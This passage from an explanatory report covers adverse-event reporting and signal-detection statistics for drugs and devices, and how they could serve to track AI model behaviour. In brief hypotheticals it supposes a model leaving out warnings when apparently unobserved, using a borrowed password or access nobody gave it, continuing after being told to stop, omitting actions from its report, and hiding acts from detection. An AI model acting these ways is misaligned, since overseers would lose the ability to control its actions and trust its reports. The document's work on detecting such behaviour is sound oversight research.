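Reports that do arrive can be late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.43 million reports that device manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% within the required 30 days and 13.6% late, including 9.1% that took more than six months. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were on time. The study's headline figure of over 1.2 million reports not submitted within the deadline includes these, but only about 600,000 were demonstrably late.

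Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Manufacturers were late with about 7% of reports of deaths, compared with 14% of reports of malfunctions, so they seem to report deaths more promptly. But among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. The researchers had to rely on each manufacturer's own statement of when it learned of the event. Manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*), so a few slow companies can distort the whole database.

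Reports about AI-enabled devices are scarce and often uninformative. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 such devices to just 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. These products aren't necessarily worse than others. Their manufacturers may simply be more conscientious about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device. Basic facts were also missing more often than in reports on devices in general:

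| Missing from the report | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Some manufacturers tried to fill these gaps and failed. In one case, the maker of the glucose monitor noted that the user refused to troubleshoot with its staff. In another, a company tried several times to reach the user and got no reply. A model developer with no contract with the hospital is likely to get even less detail than these companies got from their own customers.

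Few of the reports clearly describe an algorithm that failed. Babic and colleagues found that many events coded as algorithm malfunctions were mistakes by technicians or analysts. One glucose-monitor user had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips. In another case, a human analyst's mistake caused a patient's heart scan to come back wrongly negative. The database contained two deaths, and neither report gave any reason to blame the device. Ren and colleagues, who also counted European safety notices, found any record of a software problem for only 38 of their 903 devices and of unexpected output for only 26. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that 215 of the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019 were about products that consist only of software.

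Such low numbers might mean that the software rarely fails, or that many failures go unreported. Babic and colleagues give the example of a triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it useless. None of them would think to report this as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues also point out that some faults can't appear in a report on a single patient. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Only a comparison across many patients could reveal a problem. Similarly, if a language model left out slightly more warnings when it seemed to be unobserved, no single letter would reveal the pattern.

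Even researchers who know what to look for have trouble finding relevant entries in regulators' databases. The databases have no codes specific to AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026), so its researchers had to screen entries by hand. They tried language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough.

Vague AI reports may be worth keeping, even those that amount to "something odd happened". Ren and colleagues found 18 devices with at least one report coded as containing too little information to identify the problem. Manufacturers had recalled 9 of these, compared with under 5% of all the devices. However, the numbers are small, and a device with many reports is more likely to have a vague one among them.

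### Why people do not report

Many people who see problems never report any. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026), about 45% of health workers said they had come across harm or another adverse event involving a medical device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different surveys, and both varied widely between countries and hospitals.

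In 1976, the British drug-safety doctor William Inman proposed a list of reasons for this underreporting, which became known as the "seven deadly sins" of reporting. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023), García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries and sorted the reasons respondents gave into an expanded version of Inman's list. The right-hand column gives the average share of respondents who named each reason, in the studies where it came up.

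| Reason for not reporting a drug reaction | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what, where or how to report | 56 | 38% |
| Lack of time or interest, or forgetting | 55 | 33% |
| Belief that serious reactions are already known when a drug is sold | 30 | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
| Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was the cause | 22 | 34% |
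| No form to hand | 22 | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |
| Belief that one case adds nothing | 18 | 24% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 6 | 29% |

The number of studies that mention a reason is a poor guide to its importance, because it depends partly on what the researchers asked. Only six studies found that lack of feedback discouraged people from reporting, but in those six it mattered to nearly a third of respondents. People may also find it easier to admit to being busy than to being afraid. Response rates were as low as 16%, and people who don't answer surveys about reporting probably don't fill in reporting forms either. García-Abeijon and colleagues found that age, sex and experience made little difference, which is encouraging because a hospital can change what its staff know more easily than it can change those traits.

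### Trials of remedies

*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies of ways to increase reporting, eight of them randomised trials. All 15 studies took place in high-income countries.

Teaching had the clearest effect. Staff who received a training session, a reminder card and a reporting form sent in three times as many reports as those who carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9). Their reports of unexpected reactions rose nearly fivefold, which is promising for AI, where the unexpected cases matter most. However, Shalviri and colleagues rate the evidence as low-certainty because the results varied a lot and some of the studies may have been biased. In-person workshops seemed to work better than telephone calls of three to eight minutes.

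In almost all the studies, the effect of training lasted no more than six months, so a hospital would have to repeat it about twice a year. Tripling a low reporting rate also leaves most cases unreported. If staff reported 6% of drug reactions before the training, they would report only 18% afterwards.

There is less evidence for making reporting forms easier to fill in. In one study, hospitals added questions about drug reactions to a standard form that doctors already filled in at discharge, and the number of reports doubled. The evidence was too weak to tell whether it helped to put a link to the reporting form in patients' electronic records. It was also too weak for letters and emails, money and fines, and ward pharmacists who looked for reactions and encouraged reports.

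None of the remedies in the review gave legal protection to the person reporting. The case for confidential or privileged AI reports therefore rests on reasoning and on experience with systems such as NASA's, without a trial measuring how many more reports protection would bring. On average, about a fifth of respondents named lawsuits as a reason for not reporting, which suggests that protection would help but leave larger obstacles in place.

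No study in the review counted false reports either. Training that triples the number of reports could also triple the number that attribute harm to the wrong drug, and payments or fines might make this worse. For AI, similar measures could add to the many reports about ordinary errors.

### What should differ for AI

How these reasons apply to AI must be inferred, because the surveys were of health workers and concerned drugs, and none included military analysts.

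Not knowing what to report is probably a bigger obstacle for AI than for medicines. Doctors and pharmacists learn about side effects in training, while few nurses or analysts have learned to distinguish misaligned behaviour from error, or know whom to tell about it. A broadly worded duty to report might not help. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that vague requirements can discourage people from taking part or swamp the system with poor reports.

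Users are also more likely to believe that a problem is already known, because everyone who uses a language model has seen it make mistakes. They can correct a draft in seconds, and there is no injured patient to explain, so the most obvious reason to file a report is missing. Giving feedback to people who do report will be harder too. A developer that never receives the prompt can't tell the nurse much about what went wrong, and on a classified network the analyst may never learn whether anyone read the report.

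Confidentiality was given as a reason for not reporting in only six of the drug studies, where about 13% of respondents mentioned it. It will probably matter far more for AI, because the evidence is often the full text of a patient's record or an intelligence file. On classified networks, it may matter more than any other reason.

Lack of time should be less of an obstacle than it is for drug reports, at least where the deployer wants reports. Somebody has to copy details from a chart into a drug report, but a button beside each AI draft could attach the log entry, leaving the user to add one sentence. Links in patient records produced weak results, which is a reason for caution, though those links still led to an ordinary form. If the hospital lets a model write the report, it should use a different model from the one under suspicion.

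Doubt about the cause of a fault may or may not deter people from reporting it. An engineer can replay the prompt to check, but the nurse who notices the fault usually can't. Unless the hospital makes clear that a suspicion is enough to report, the nurse will face the same doubt as a doctor who is unsure what made a patient ill.

Fear of blame will depend on who finds the fault. A nurse who catches a wrong dose has little to fear, but a doctor who notices a mistake in a letter they signed last week might prefer to keep quiet. So might an analyst who passed a model's summary to a commander without checking it. At a hospital that built its own tool, the reports may go to the team that built it.

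Deployers can measure the combined effect of all this on reporting by planting known faults in an AI's work. The same can't be done with drugs, because nobody may harm patients to see whether their doctors report it. A hospital could plant faults in a few AI-drafted letters, stop those letters before they reached patients, and count how many faults staff corrected and how many they reported. A military command could do the same in an exercise by having an agent leave a step out of its report. The planted faults would have to be rare, or staff would check more carefully than usual. The test would also measure reporting only for the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to plant.

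## How pooled reports are turned into warnings

Suppose a national database contains 12 reports that link a product, M, with a harmful event, B. Whether 12 is a lot depends on how many people used M, how often B happens without it, and how many cases nobody reported. Regulators often know none of these. Since the 1990s, drug regulators have worked around this by comparing the reports on each product with the reports on all the others, and the same arithmetic applies to language models.

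### Comparing shares when exposure is unknown

Suppose the database holds 10,000 reports. Event B appears in 12 of the 400 reports on product M (3%) and in 60 of the 9,600 reports on other products (0.625%). The formulas below use the letters in the table for the four counts.

| | Event B | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product M | 12 (*a*) | 388 (*b*) | 400 |
| Other products | 60 (*c*) | 9,540 (*d*) | 9,600 |
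| Total | 72 | 9,928 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides M's share by the share for the other products:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.03 / 0.00625 = 4.8

Event B's share of M's reports is therefore almost five times its share of everyone else's. The formula doesn't include the number of users. If M had ten times as many users, with the same rates of problems and reporting, it would have about 4,000 reports, 120 of them about B, and the share would still be 3%.

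The comparison assumes that the other products are varied and mostly unrelated to B. The share of their reports that mention B then shows roughly how often B is reported regardless of product. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) can make this assumption fairly safely because its database is huge. *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) put it at about ten million reports and half a million drugs.

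With only 12 reports, chance could explain part of the difference. EMA's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) measures the uncertainty with the standard deviation of the PRR's natural logarithm:

*s* = √(1/*a* + 1/*c* − 1/(*a* + *b*) − 1/(*c* + *d*))

Here *s* is 0.312. Dividing and multiplying the PRR by *e* to the power of 1.96*s*, about 1.84, gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 8.8. Most of the width comes from the 12 reports, since 1/12 is five times the next largest term, 1/60.

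Many analysts prefer the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which compares reports of B with reports of everything else:

ROR = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = (12 × 9,540) / (388 × 60) = 4.9

Its 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 9.2. The ROR and the PRR are nearly equal when the event makes up a small share of the reports.

A third approach starts from the count that analysts would expect if products and events had no connection. Event B makes up 72 of the 10,000 reports, so M's 400 reports should include 400 × 72 / 10,000 = 2.88 of them. The information component (IC) compares this expected count, *E*, with the observed count, *O*, on a scale where each extra point means a doubling. With a small correction that *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug, also uses, the formula is:

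IC = log₂[(*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5 / 3.38) = 1.9

An IC of 0 means B is as common as expected, and an IC of 1.9 means it is about 3.7 times as common. That ratio is lower than the PRR because the expected count includes M's own 12 reports, which brings the ratio down to 4.2, and the added halves bring it down further.

### Alarm thresholds

A large database contains millions of pairs of products and events, so regulators need a rule for choosing which pairs a person should look at. The table gives the usual thresholds, most of which appear in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the methods.

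| Measure | In the example | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PRR with its interval | 4.8 (2.6 to 8.8) | Lower limit of 1 or more, and at least 3 reports |
| PRR with chi-squared | 4.8, with a chi-squared of 30 | PRR of 2 or more, chi-squared of 4 or more, and at least 3 reports |
| ROR with its interval | 4.9 (2.6 to 9.2) | Lower limit above 1, and at least 3 or 5 reports |
| IC | 1.9 (lower limit just under 1) | Lower limit of the 95% interval above 0 |
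| Empirical Bayes geometric mean | Depends on the whole database | Lower limit of the 90% interval, called EB05, of 2 or more |

Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what they would be if M and B were unrelated. It equals (*ad* − *bc*)² × *N* / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)], where *N* is the total number of reports.

M passes every test that the four counts allow, but these results are not independent evidence because each test uses the same counts. Some studies, such as *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility*, require a pair to pass several tests at once. This removes some weak findings, but any bias in the reports affects all the tests.

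The thresholds are conventions. The combination of PRR and chi-squared comes from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001). When EMA adopted the paper's thresholds, it acknowledged that there was no "gold standard". A low threshold gives staff too many pairs to examine, while a high one delays or prevents warnings.

Crossing a threshold doesn't prove that M causes B, or that M's users are 4.8 times as likely to suffer it. EMA therefore calls the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and treats it as a potential safety signal only after somebody has checked the data and the medical details. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* criticises many published studies for skipping this step and presenting the ratios as risks. A proper check includes finding out whether the reaction is already known and reading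 what the reporters wrote. Reviewers particularly value cases where the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again, which is the closest medical equivalent to replaying a prompt.

Regulators can also compare a product's current reports with its past ones. A sudden rise in M's reports could mean a bad batch or a new way of using the product, yet it might barely change a ratio calculated over many years. But reports also rise when sales do, and EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cautions that researchers have done little to test how well such comparisons work.

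### Why one or two reports count for little

Ratios are least reliable for rare pairs. If the expected count is 0.001, a single coincidental report gives a ratio of 1,000. Such coincidences are unavoidable in a large database. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) used FDA reports on 1,398 drugs and 952 events, which make about 1.3 million possible pairs. Most of those pairs had one report or none.

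DuMouchel's solution was to judge each pair partly by what is normal for all the others. The method calculates an expected count for every pair, then uses the whole table to estimate how the true ratios vary, which usually shows that most are near 1 and a few are much higher. It then combines this general pattern with the pair's own reports. If a pair has only one report, the general pattern dominates and pulls the estimate towards 1, but if it has a hundred, its own reports dominate. Statisticians call the pull towards 1 shrinkage, and the resulting estimate is the empirical Bayes geometric mean.

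The FDA uses a later version of this method for routine screening. In its data, a pair with one report and a raw ratio of 10,000 gets an estimate close to 1. Clear signals become much easier to obtain once a pair has about four reports.

The halves in the IC formula are a simpler, fixed form of shrinkage. The table applies them to an invented pair that always has five times as many reports as expected. The rule raises an alarm once the lower limit of the ratio is above 1, which is the same as the lower limit of the IC being above 0.

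| Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | Lower 95% limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.8 | 0.5 | No |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | No |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.0 | Yes |

Shrinkage reduces false alarms but delays warnings. For a product with a small share of the database, the ordinary PRR rule would flag this pair at the third report, when the PRR's lower limit would be about 1.6. With shrinkage, the alarm comes at the fourth. If people report one case every six months, the harm continues for another half-year before the alarm. With this form of shrinkage, one or two reports can never raise an alarm, however small the expected count. A regulator that wants to act on a single alarming report needs another way to find it.

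### How well the ratios find known problems

Researchers usually test a statistic on side effects that regulators have since recognised, checking whether and when it would have flagged them in older reports. Sensitivity is the share of known side effects that the statistic flags. Precision is the share of flags that correspond to known side effects, so a precision of 10% means that nine in ten flags are apparently false.

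EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) is the fullest comparison of the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) with regulators' ordinary methods. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 405 medically important reactions to the official information on 191 products. The researchers applied the PRR to the reports as they had accumulated, then compared the date it first flagged each reaction with the date regulators had identified the problem by their ordinary methods.

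| When the PRR flagged the reaction | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than established methods | 217 | 54% |
| Later than established methods | 79 | 20% |
| Not during the study | 109 | 27% |

When the PRR was ahead, its average lead was 2.45 years. That would have been a large gain for patients, but the average leaves out the other 188 reactions, so it overstates the benefit of replacing people with statistics. The researchers found a clear explanation for most of those 188 failures, but not for 77. They recommended using both people and statistics.

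The early warnings would also have meant extra work, because the PRR produced 1,561 flags that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction it caught early. A regulator with trained staff might consider that well worth the effort, but it would be less worthwhile if each evaluation meant asking a hospital to search confidential records.

Evans and colleagues had found a much higher share of genuine reactions in British data. They obtained 481 flags for 1996–8 from the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation. But doctors were watching these new drugs closely, and flagging a well-known side effect is of little use.

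Performance looks worse when a whole database is screened. Candore reported how several rules performed in EMA's database, including two that don't use a ratio. One picks out "designated medical events", which are serious conditions that drugs often cause, and the other picks out important events in which a patient died.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ROR's lower limit above 1, at least 3 reports | 40.6% | 11.0% |
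| ROR's lower limit above 1, at least 5 reports | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| Designated medical event | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| Important event with a death | 40.9% | 5.4% |

About 89% of the flags from the three-report rule were therefore false by this measure, as were 85% of those from the five-report rule. Some of these flags may have pointed to real reactions that nobody had confirmed yet, so the true figures could be lower. Waiting for five reports cuts the number of flags by more than a third and loses about an eighth of the true ones. EMA waits for only three reports on drugs under additional monitoring, because delay is more dangerous for those drugs.

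Raising the minimum number of reports is usually better than requiring a larger ratio. A drug that raises a risk only slightly may never produce a large ratio, but if enough people take it, the reports will eventually accumulate. EMA therefore advises against setting the threshold for the lower limit above 1.

The list of designated events catches cases that the ratios miss. Among pairs that the three-report rule did not flag, 14.4% of those involving a listed event were known reactions, a higher precision than the rule itself achieved. EMA reviews a pair if either a ratio or one of these medical rules flags it. When it adopted this combined approach, the number of pairs to review fell from 134,396 to 74,707, while the number of validated signals rose from three to seven. That rise is encouraging but too small to be strong evidence that the approach works better.

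The choice of statistic seems to matter less than where analysts set the threshold. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a comparison of several methods in databases run by national agencies, international organisations and drug companies. No method was consistently best, and gains in sensitivity often came with losses in precision. All the methods became less precise the longer a drug had been on the market, partly because a wider range of patients used it and reports of unrelated events accumulated. In slides, Candore shows the same trade-off and concludes that regulators might as well choose whichever statistic is easiest to use.

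There is less evidence about devices, but one case involves Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The leads could fracture and cause the device to give needless shocks. People using traditional methods detected the problem in January 2007, and the manufacturer withdrew the leads that October. According to the FDA, a later analysis of the same database showed that people using statistics could have detected the problem in March 2006, ten months before it was found. However, the researchers who did this analysis already knew which product to look at.

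### Repeated tests when exposure is known

Some organisations know who used a product. A health insurer, for example, records which children got a vaccine, on what day, and whether they later went to hospital. Analysts can compare the number of hospital visits after vaccination with the number expected from background rates, without waiting for anyone to report a suspicion.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC and several American health plans set up in 1990, works this way. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, explains that after two safety failures, the Datalink's researchers wanted to check new vaccines every week. One failure was Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine that raised the risk of a dangerous bowel blockage more than twentyfold in the days after vaccination. More than 500,000 infants received it before it was withdrawn in 1999.

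Checking the pooled reports every week makes a false alarm more likely, because each test is another chance for one. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is run ten times at even intervals as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to almost one in five.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, lets analysts check the data repeatedly but requires them to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to test for. When Davis and colleagues monitored one new childhood vaccine, they reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they tested for a 20% increase or a doubling. The conclusions differed because a true increase of 20% would produce data that look more like no increase than like a doubling.

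Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It estimates the increase from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. For counts of rare events, the test statistic at each look is

LLR = *O* × ln(*O* / *E*) − (*O* − *E*)

Analysts set the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) to zero if there are no more events than expected. If background rates predict 2.88 cases among the vaccinated children so far and 12 have occurred, the LLR is 8.0. The data are then about 3,000 times as likely under the best-fitting rate as under the background rate.

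Analysts choose the alarm level before monitoring starts. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts can simulate the whole monitoring programme a million times on the assumption that the vaccine is harmless. They record the highest LLR in each simulation and pick the level that only 5% of simulations exceed. The level is usually around 3 or 4, so an LLR of 8.0 would raise an alarm. Because the simulations include every planned look at the data, the 5% is the chance of a false alarm over the whole programme.

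The Datalink's best-known success of this kind concerns ProQuad, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox introduced in the United States in 2005. Weekly monitoring found extra seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination, nearly all of them due to fever. Children who got the combined vaccine had about twice the risk of those who got the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Further analyses confirmed this, and the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless the parents preferred the combined vaccine.

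The same monitoring can also help identify false alarms. In 2005 doctors reported a few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after a new meningitis vaccine, Menactra. The reports alone could not show whether the cases were coincidental. Datalink data showed no increase in the syndrome among vaccinated people, and vaccinations continued while researchers prepared a larger study.

The best recent test of speed is *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The researchers went back through the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people in South Korea and applied MaxSPRT month by month, using only the data available at each date. MaxSPRT flagged anaphylaxis at the end of April 2021 and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, at the end of September, both before the regulator acted. It raised no alarm for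 heart attacks or for a bowel condition that the researchers included because vaccines shouldn't cause it.

But the researchers chose these outcomes when they already knew which ones the vaccines could cause. MaxSPRT tests only events listed beforehand, while a ratio can pick out any event that people report. A regulator looking for unfamiliar harm therefore still needs spontaneous reports, even with perfect exposure data.

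Knowing the exposure doesn't remove bias either. Early in the Datalink's work, an old whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over the years. The error disappeared only when researchers adjusted for this trend.

Schuemie and colleagues measured the effect of such biases. They looked for links between the 2009 swine flu vaccine and 93 conditions it could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm had to be false. They compared vaccinated people either with patients from the previous year or with themselves at other times. They also tried calibration, which uses the errors for these unrelated conditions to estimate how far off the method tends to be, then raises the threshold for an alarm accordingly.

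| Adjustment | False alarms, compared with the previous year | False alarms, compared with the same people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous year, the false-alarm rate with MaxSPRT alone was still more than three times the 5% target, so bias raised it more than repeated looks at the data did. This matters because historical comparisons are the norm. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer employees, found that 14 of 18 recent vaccine monitoring studies used them, and that only six of the 18 followed up their results with a more rigorous study.

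Hospital records and insurance claims can arrive weeks late, so some Datalink studies lose some speed by waiting 12 weeks before analysing a period. Records can also change later. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume the data from earlier analyses stay the same.

### Publicity, duplicates and masking

Ratios of spontaneous reports are even easier to distort, since they depend on who decides to report. A news story that links M with B will prompt people to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. If it brings in another 12 reports of B, M's PRR almost doubles, from 4.8 to 9.3, although the product is no more dangerous. Publicity that makes people report every problem with M more often distorts the ratio much less, because B's share of the reports hardly changes.

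Lawsuits have a similar effect, because lawyers may submit many reports about one alleged injury. Candore explains that EMA leaves these reports out when it calculates the ratio but reads them when it evaluates the problem. That seems a sensible compromise, because a case reported by a lawyer may still be real.

Duplicates occur when a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer each report the same case. If four of the 12 reports on M and B were duplicates, the PRR would be 3.2. The effect is worse for rare events, because a single case reported three times meets a minimum of three reports.

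Heavy reporting of one product can hide a problem with another, an effect analysts call masking. Suppose the database also contained a product K with 400 reports, 240 of them about event B. The products other than M would then have 300 reports of B out of 10,000, or 3%. M's share is also 3%, so its PRR would drop from 4.8 to 1.0 and the alarm would disappear. Analysts can fix this by repeating the calculation without K, if they notice that K accounts for most of the reports of B.

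Reports of M's other side effects can also hide the problem. If people sent in twice as many of them, 776 instead of 388, M's PRR for event B would fall to 2.4 even though B was just as common. Conversely, a product that causes few other complaints can have a high PRR for B without posing any extra risk, because B makes up a larger share of its reports.

### Confounding by type of patient

Even when reports are accurate and complete, a ratio can mislead if different kinds of people use different products. The table below splits the original example by age, assuming that mainly older people take M and that only older people suffer event B.

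| | Reports on M that mention B | Reports on other products that mention B | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 65 | 12 of 360 (3.3%) | 60 of 1,800 (3.3%) | 1.0 |
| Younger patients | 0 of 40 | 0 of 7,800 | None |
| All patients | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | 60 of 9,600 (0.6%) | 4.8 |

Among older patients, event B is no more common in reports on M than in reports on anything else. The ratio is 4.8 only because M's users are older. A patient's disease can also produce a misleading ratio, and probably did so for the 13% of flags that Evans and colleagues attributed to underlying illness.

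The usual remedy is to calculate the ratio separately for each group. EMA reports that this improved both sensitivity and precision in large international databases, and that age and country were among the most useful groupings. Separate ratios worked better than combining the groups into one adjusted figure. In a small database, the groups may contain too few reports for this to help. The reports must also include the detail used to group them, and the reports on AI-enabled devices often lacked even the date.

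### When under-reporting cancels out

Missing reports don't necessarily change the ratio. If people had reported exactly one in ten of the cases in each cell of the original table, the PRR would be 4.8 with or without the missing reports.

The ROR shows the condition more generally. Let *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄ be the shares of cases that people report in cells *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Then

measured ROR = true ROR × (*r*₁ × *r*₄) / (*r*₂ × *r*₃)

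If all four shares are equal, they cancel out. They also cancel if people underreport all events with M to the same degree, because *r*₁ and *r*₂ fall together, or if they underreport event B to the same degree for every product, because *r*₁ and *r*₃ fall together. The PRR behaves almost identically when the event is rare. The ratio is distorted when people are unusually likely or unlikely to report B with M in particular. The table changes only the share of M's 120 true cases of B that people report, and keeps the other three shares at 10%.

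| Share of M's cases of B that people report | Reports of B with M | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 6 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 12 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 36 | 13.6 |

Differences this large occur in practice, for example in the reporting of anaphylaxis after different vaccines in the United States. One vaccine's ratio could be almost six times that of an equally safe vaccine, unless the reporting of other events varied in the same way.

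The blood thinner Pradaxa is a likely example, and the FDA cites it to show that the number of reports may not match the risk. The agency received many reports of serious bleeding after the drug was launched in 2010. Doctors had known for decades that the older drug warfarin causes bleeding, so they had little reason to report another case, but bleeding on a new drug seemed worth reporting. When the FDA examined health insurance and administrative records in 2012, new users of Pradaxa did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin.

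Unequal reporting can also hide a danger to one group. Chhikara and Hammad (2025), in *Rethinking drug safety signal detection and causality assessment*, argue that patients with poor access to care, or little trust in medical institutions, may report fewer drug reactions. A drug that harmed mainly those patients could look safe.

Under-reporting delays the warning even when it cancels out of the ratio. If people reported only a quarter as many cases in every cell, the PRR would remain 4.8, but only three reports would pair B with M, and the interval would widen to between 1.4 and 16. A rule that requires three reports would only just flag the pair, and one that requires five would miss it. Concealment is more damaging because it affects particular pairs. If one model hid a certain kind of act better than other models, only *r*₁ would fall, and the model that most needed investigating could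 have an ordinary ratio.

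## Applying the statistics to AI models

Drug regulators can calculate these ratios because every report names a drug and a reaction, and reporters everywhere use much the same names. Reports about AI models have no agreed names for the model or the behaviour. Before anyone can count how often model M shows behaviour B, somebody has to decide which copies count as M and which events count as B.

### Which copies count as the same model

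Two hospitals using the same AI model may be running quite different systems, whereas two packs of the same drug contain the same chemical. The hospitals may have different versions of the model, or one may have fine-tuned its copy by training it further. Their system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer puts before every conversation, will probably differ, and so may the tools they give the model. Any of these differences can cause a fault or remove it. For example, a model can't use a borrowed password on a second database if it has no access to that database, and a system prompt that asks for short letters might make a model leave out drug warnings.

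A useful report would therefore record the base model and version, the checksum of the weights, any fine-tuning, the system prompt and the tools. Existing templates cover some of this. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft has fields for a product's registration, serial or batch number and software version. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, asks more about how people were using the system and how autonomously it worked. A batch number would identify a commercial product well, but it wouldn't reveal that the hospital had rewritten the prompt the week before.

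Analysts also need to know which products share a model. Suppose ten products from different companies are built on the same base model, and a database holds 400 reports on each, 12 of them (3%) about behaviour B. It also holds 6,000 reports on products built on other models, 30 of them (0.5%) about B. If an analyst compares any one of the ten products with everything else, the PRR is only 2.1, because the other nine raise the rate of B reports in the comparison group. If the analyst groups the ten by base model, the PRR is 6.0.

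Very fine distinctions leave too few reports for each product. If every hospital's fine-tuned copy counted as a separate product, most would have one report or none, and none of the usual rules would work. The best solution is probably to record each detail in its own field and calculate the ratio at several levels, much as a drug regulator can look at a substance, a brand or a single batch, although each extra level will add some false alarms.

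### Which events count as the same behaviour

Drug regulators code reactions with terms from a shared medical dictionary, but the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some based on the harm and others on the cause of the failure. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. They also point out that such schemes become outdated. A scheme based on AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

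Neither harm nor cause works well for misaligned behaviour. The borrowed password harmed nobody, and nobody knows the cause when a report first arrives. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose grouping incidents that share a root cause, so that many small incidents can count as one serious one. When they tried their rules on ten cases, this grouping picked up two kinds of harm, from deepfakes and from conversations with chatbots, that looked minor in individual incidents. But investigators would often have to find the root cause before they could group the incidents.

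First reports could use categories based on what a nurse or analyst can observe directly, such as "carried on after being told to stop", "left an action out of its report" or "used access that nobody had given it". The reporter would not have to judge whether the behaviour was intentional. But ordinary errors would end up in the same categories as misaligned behaviour, and investigators would have to separate them later.

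Developers would also have to agree on the categories. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations with Claude. Nobody can combine the two figures, because the categories only partly overlap and one figure is a share of users while the other is a share of conversations. Gomez and colleagues note that banks could monitor their operational losses against set limits only after they had agreed on event categories.

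### When there is nothing to compare with

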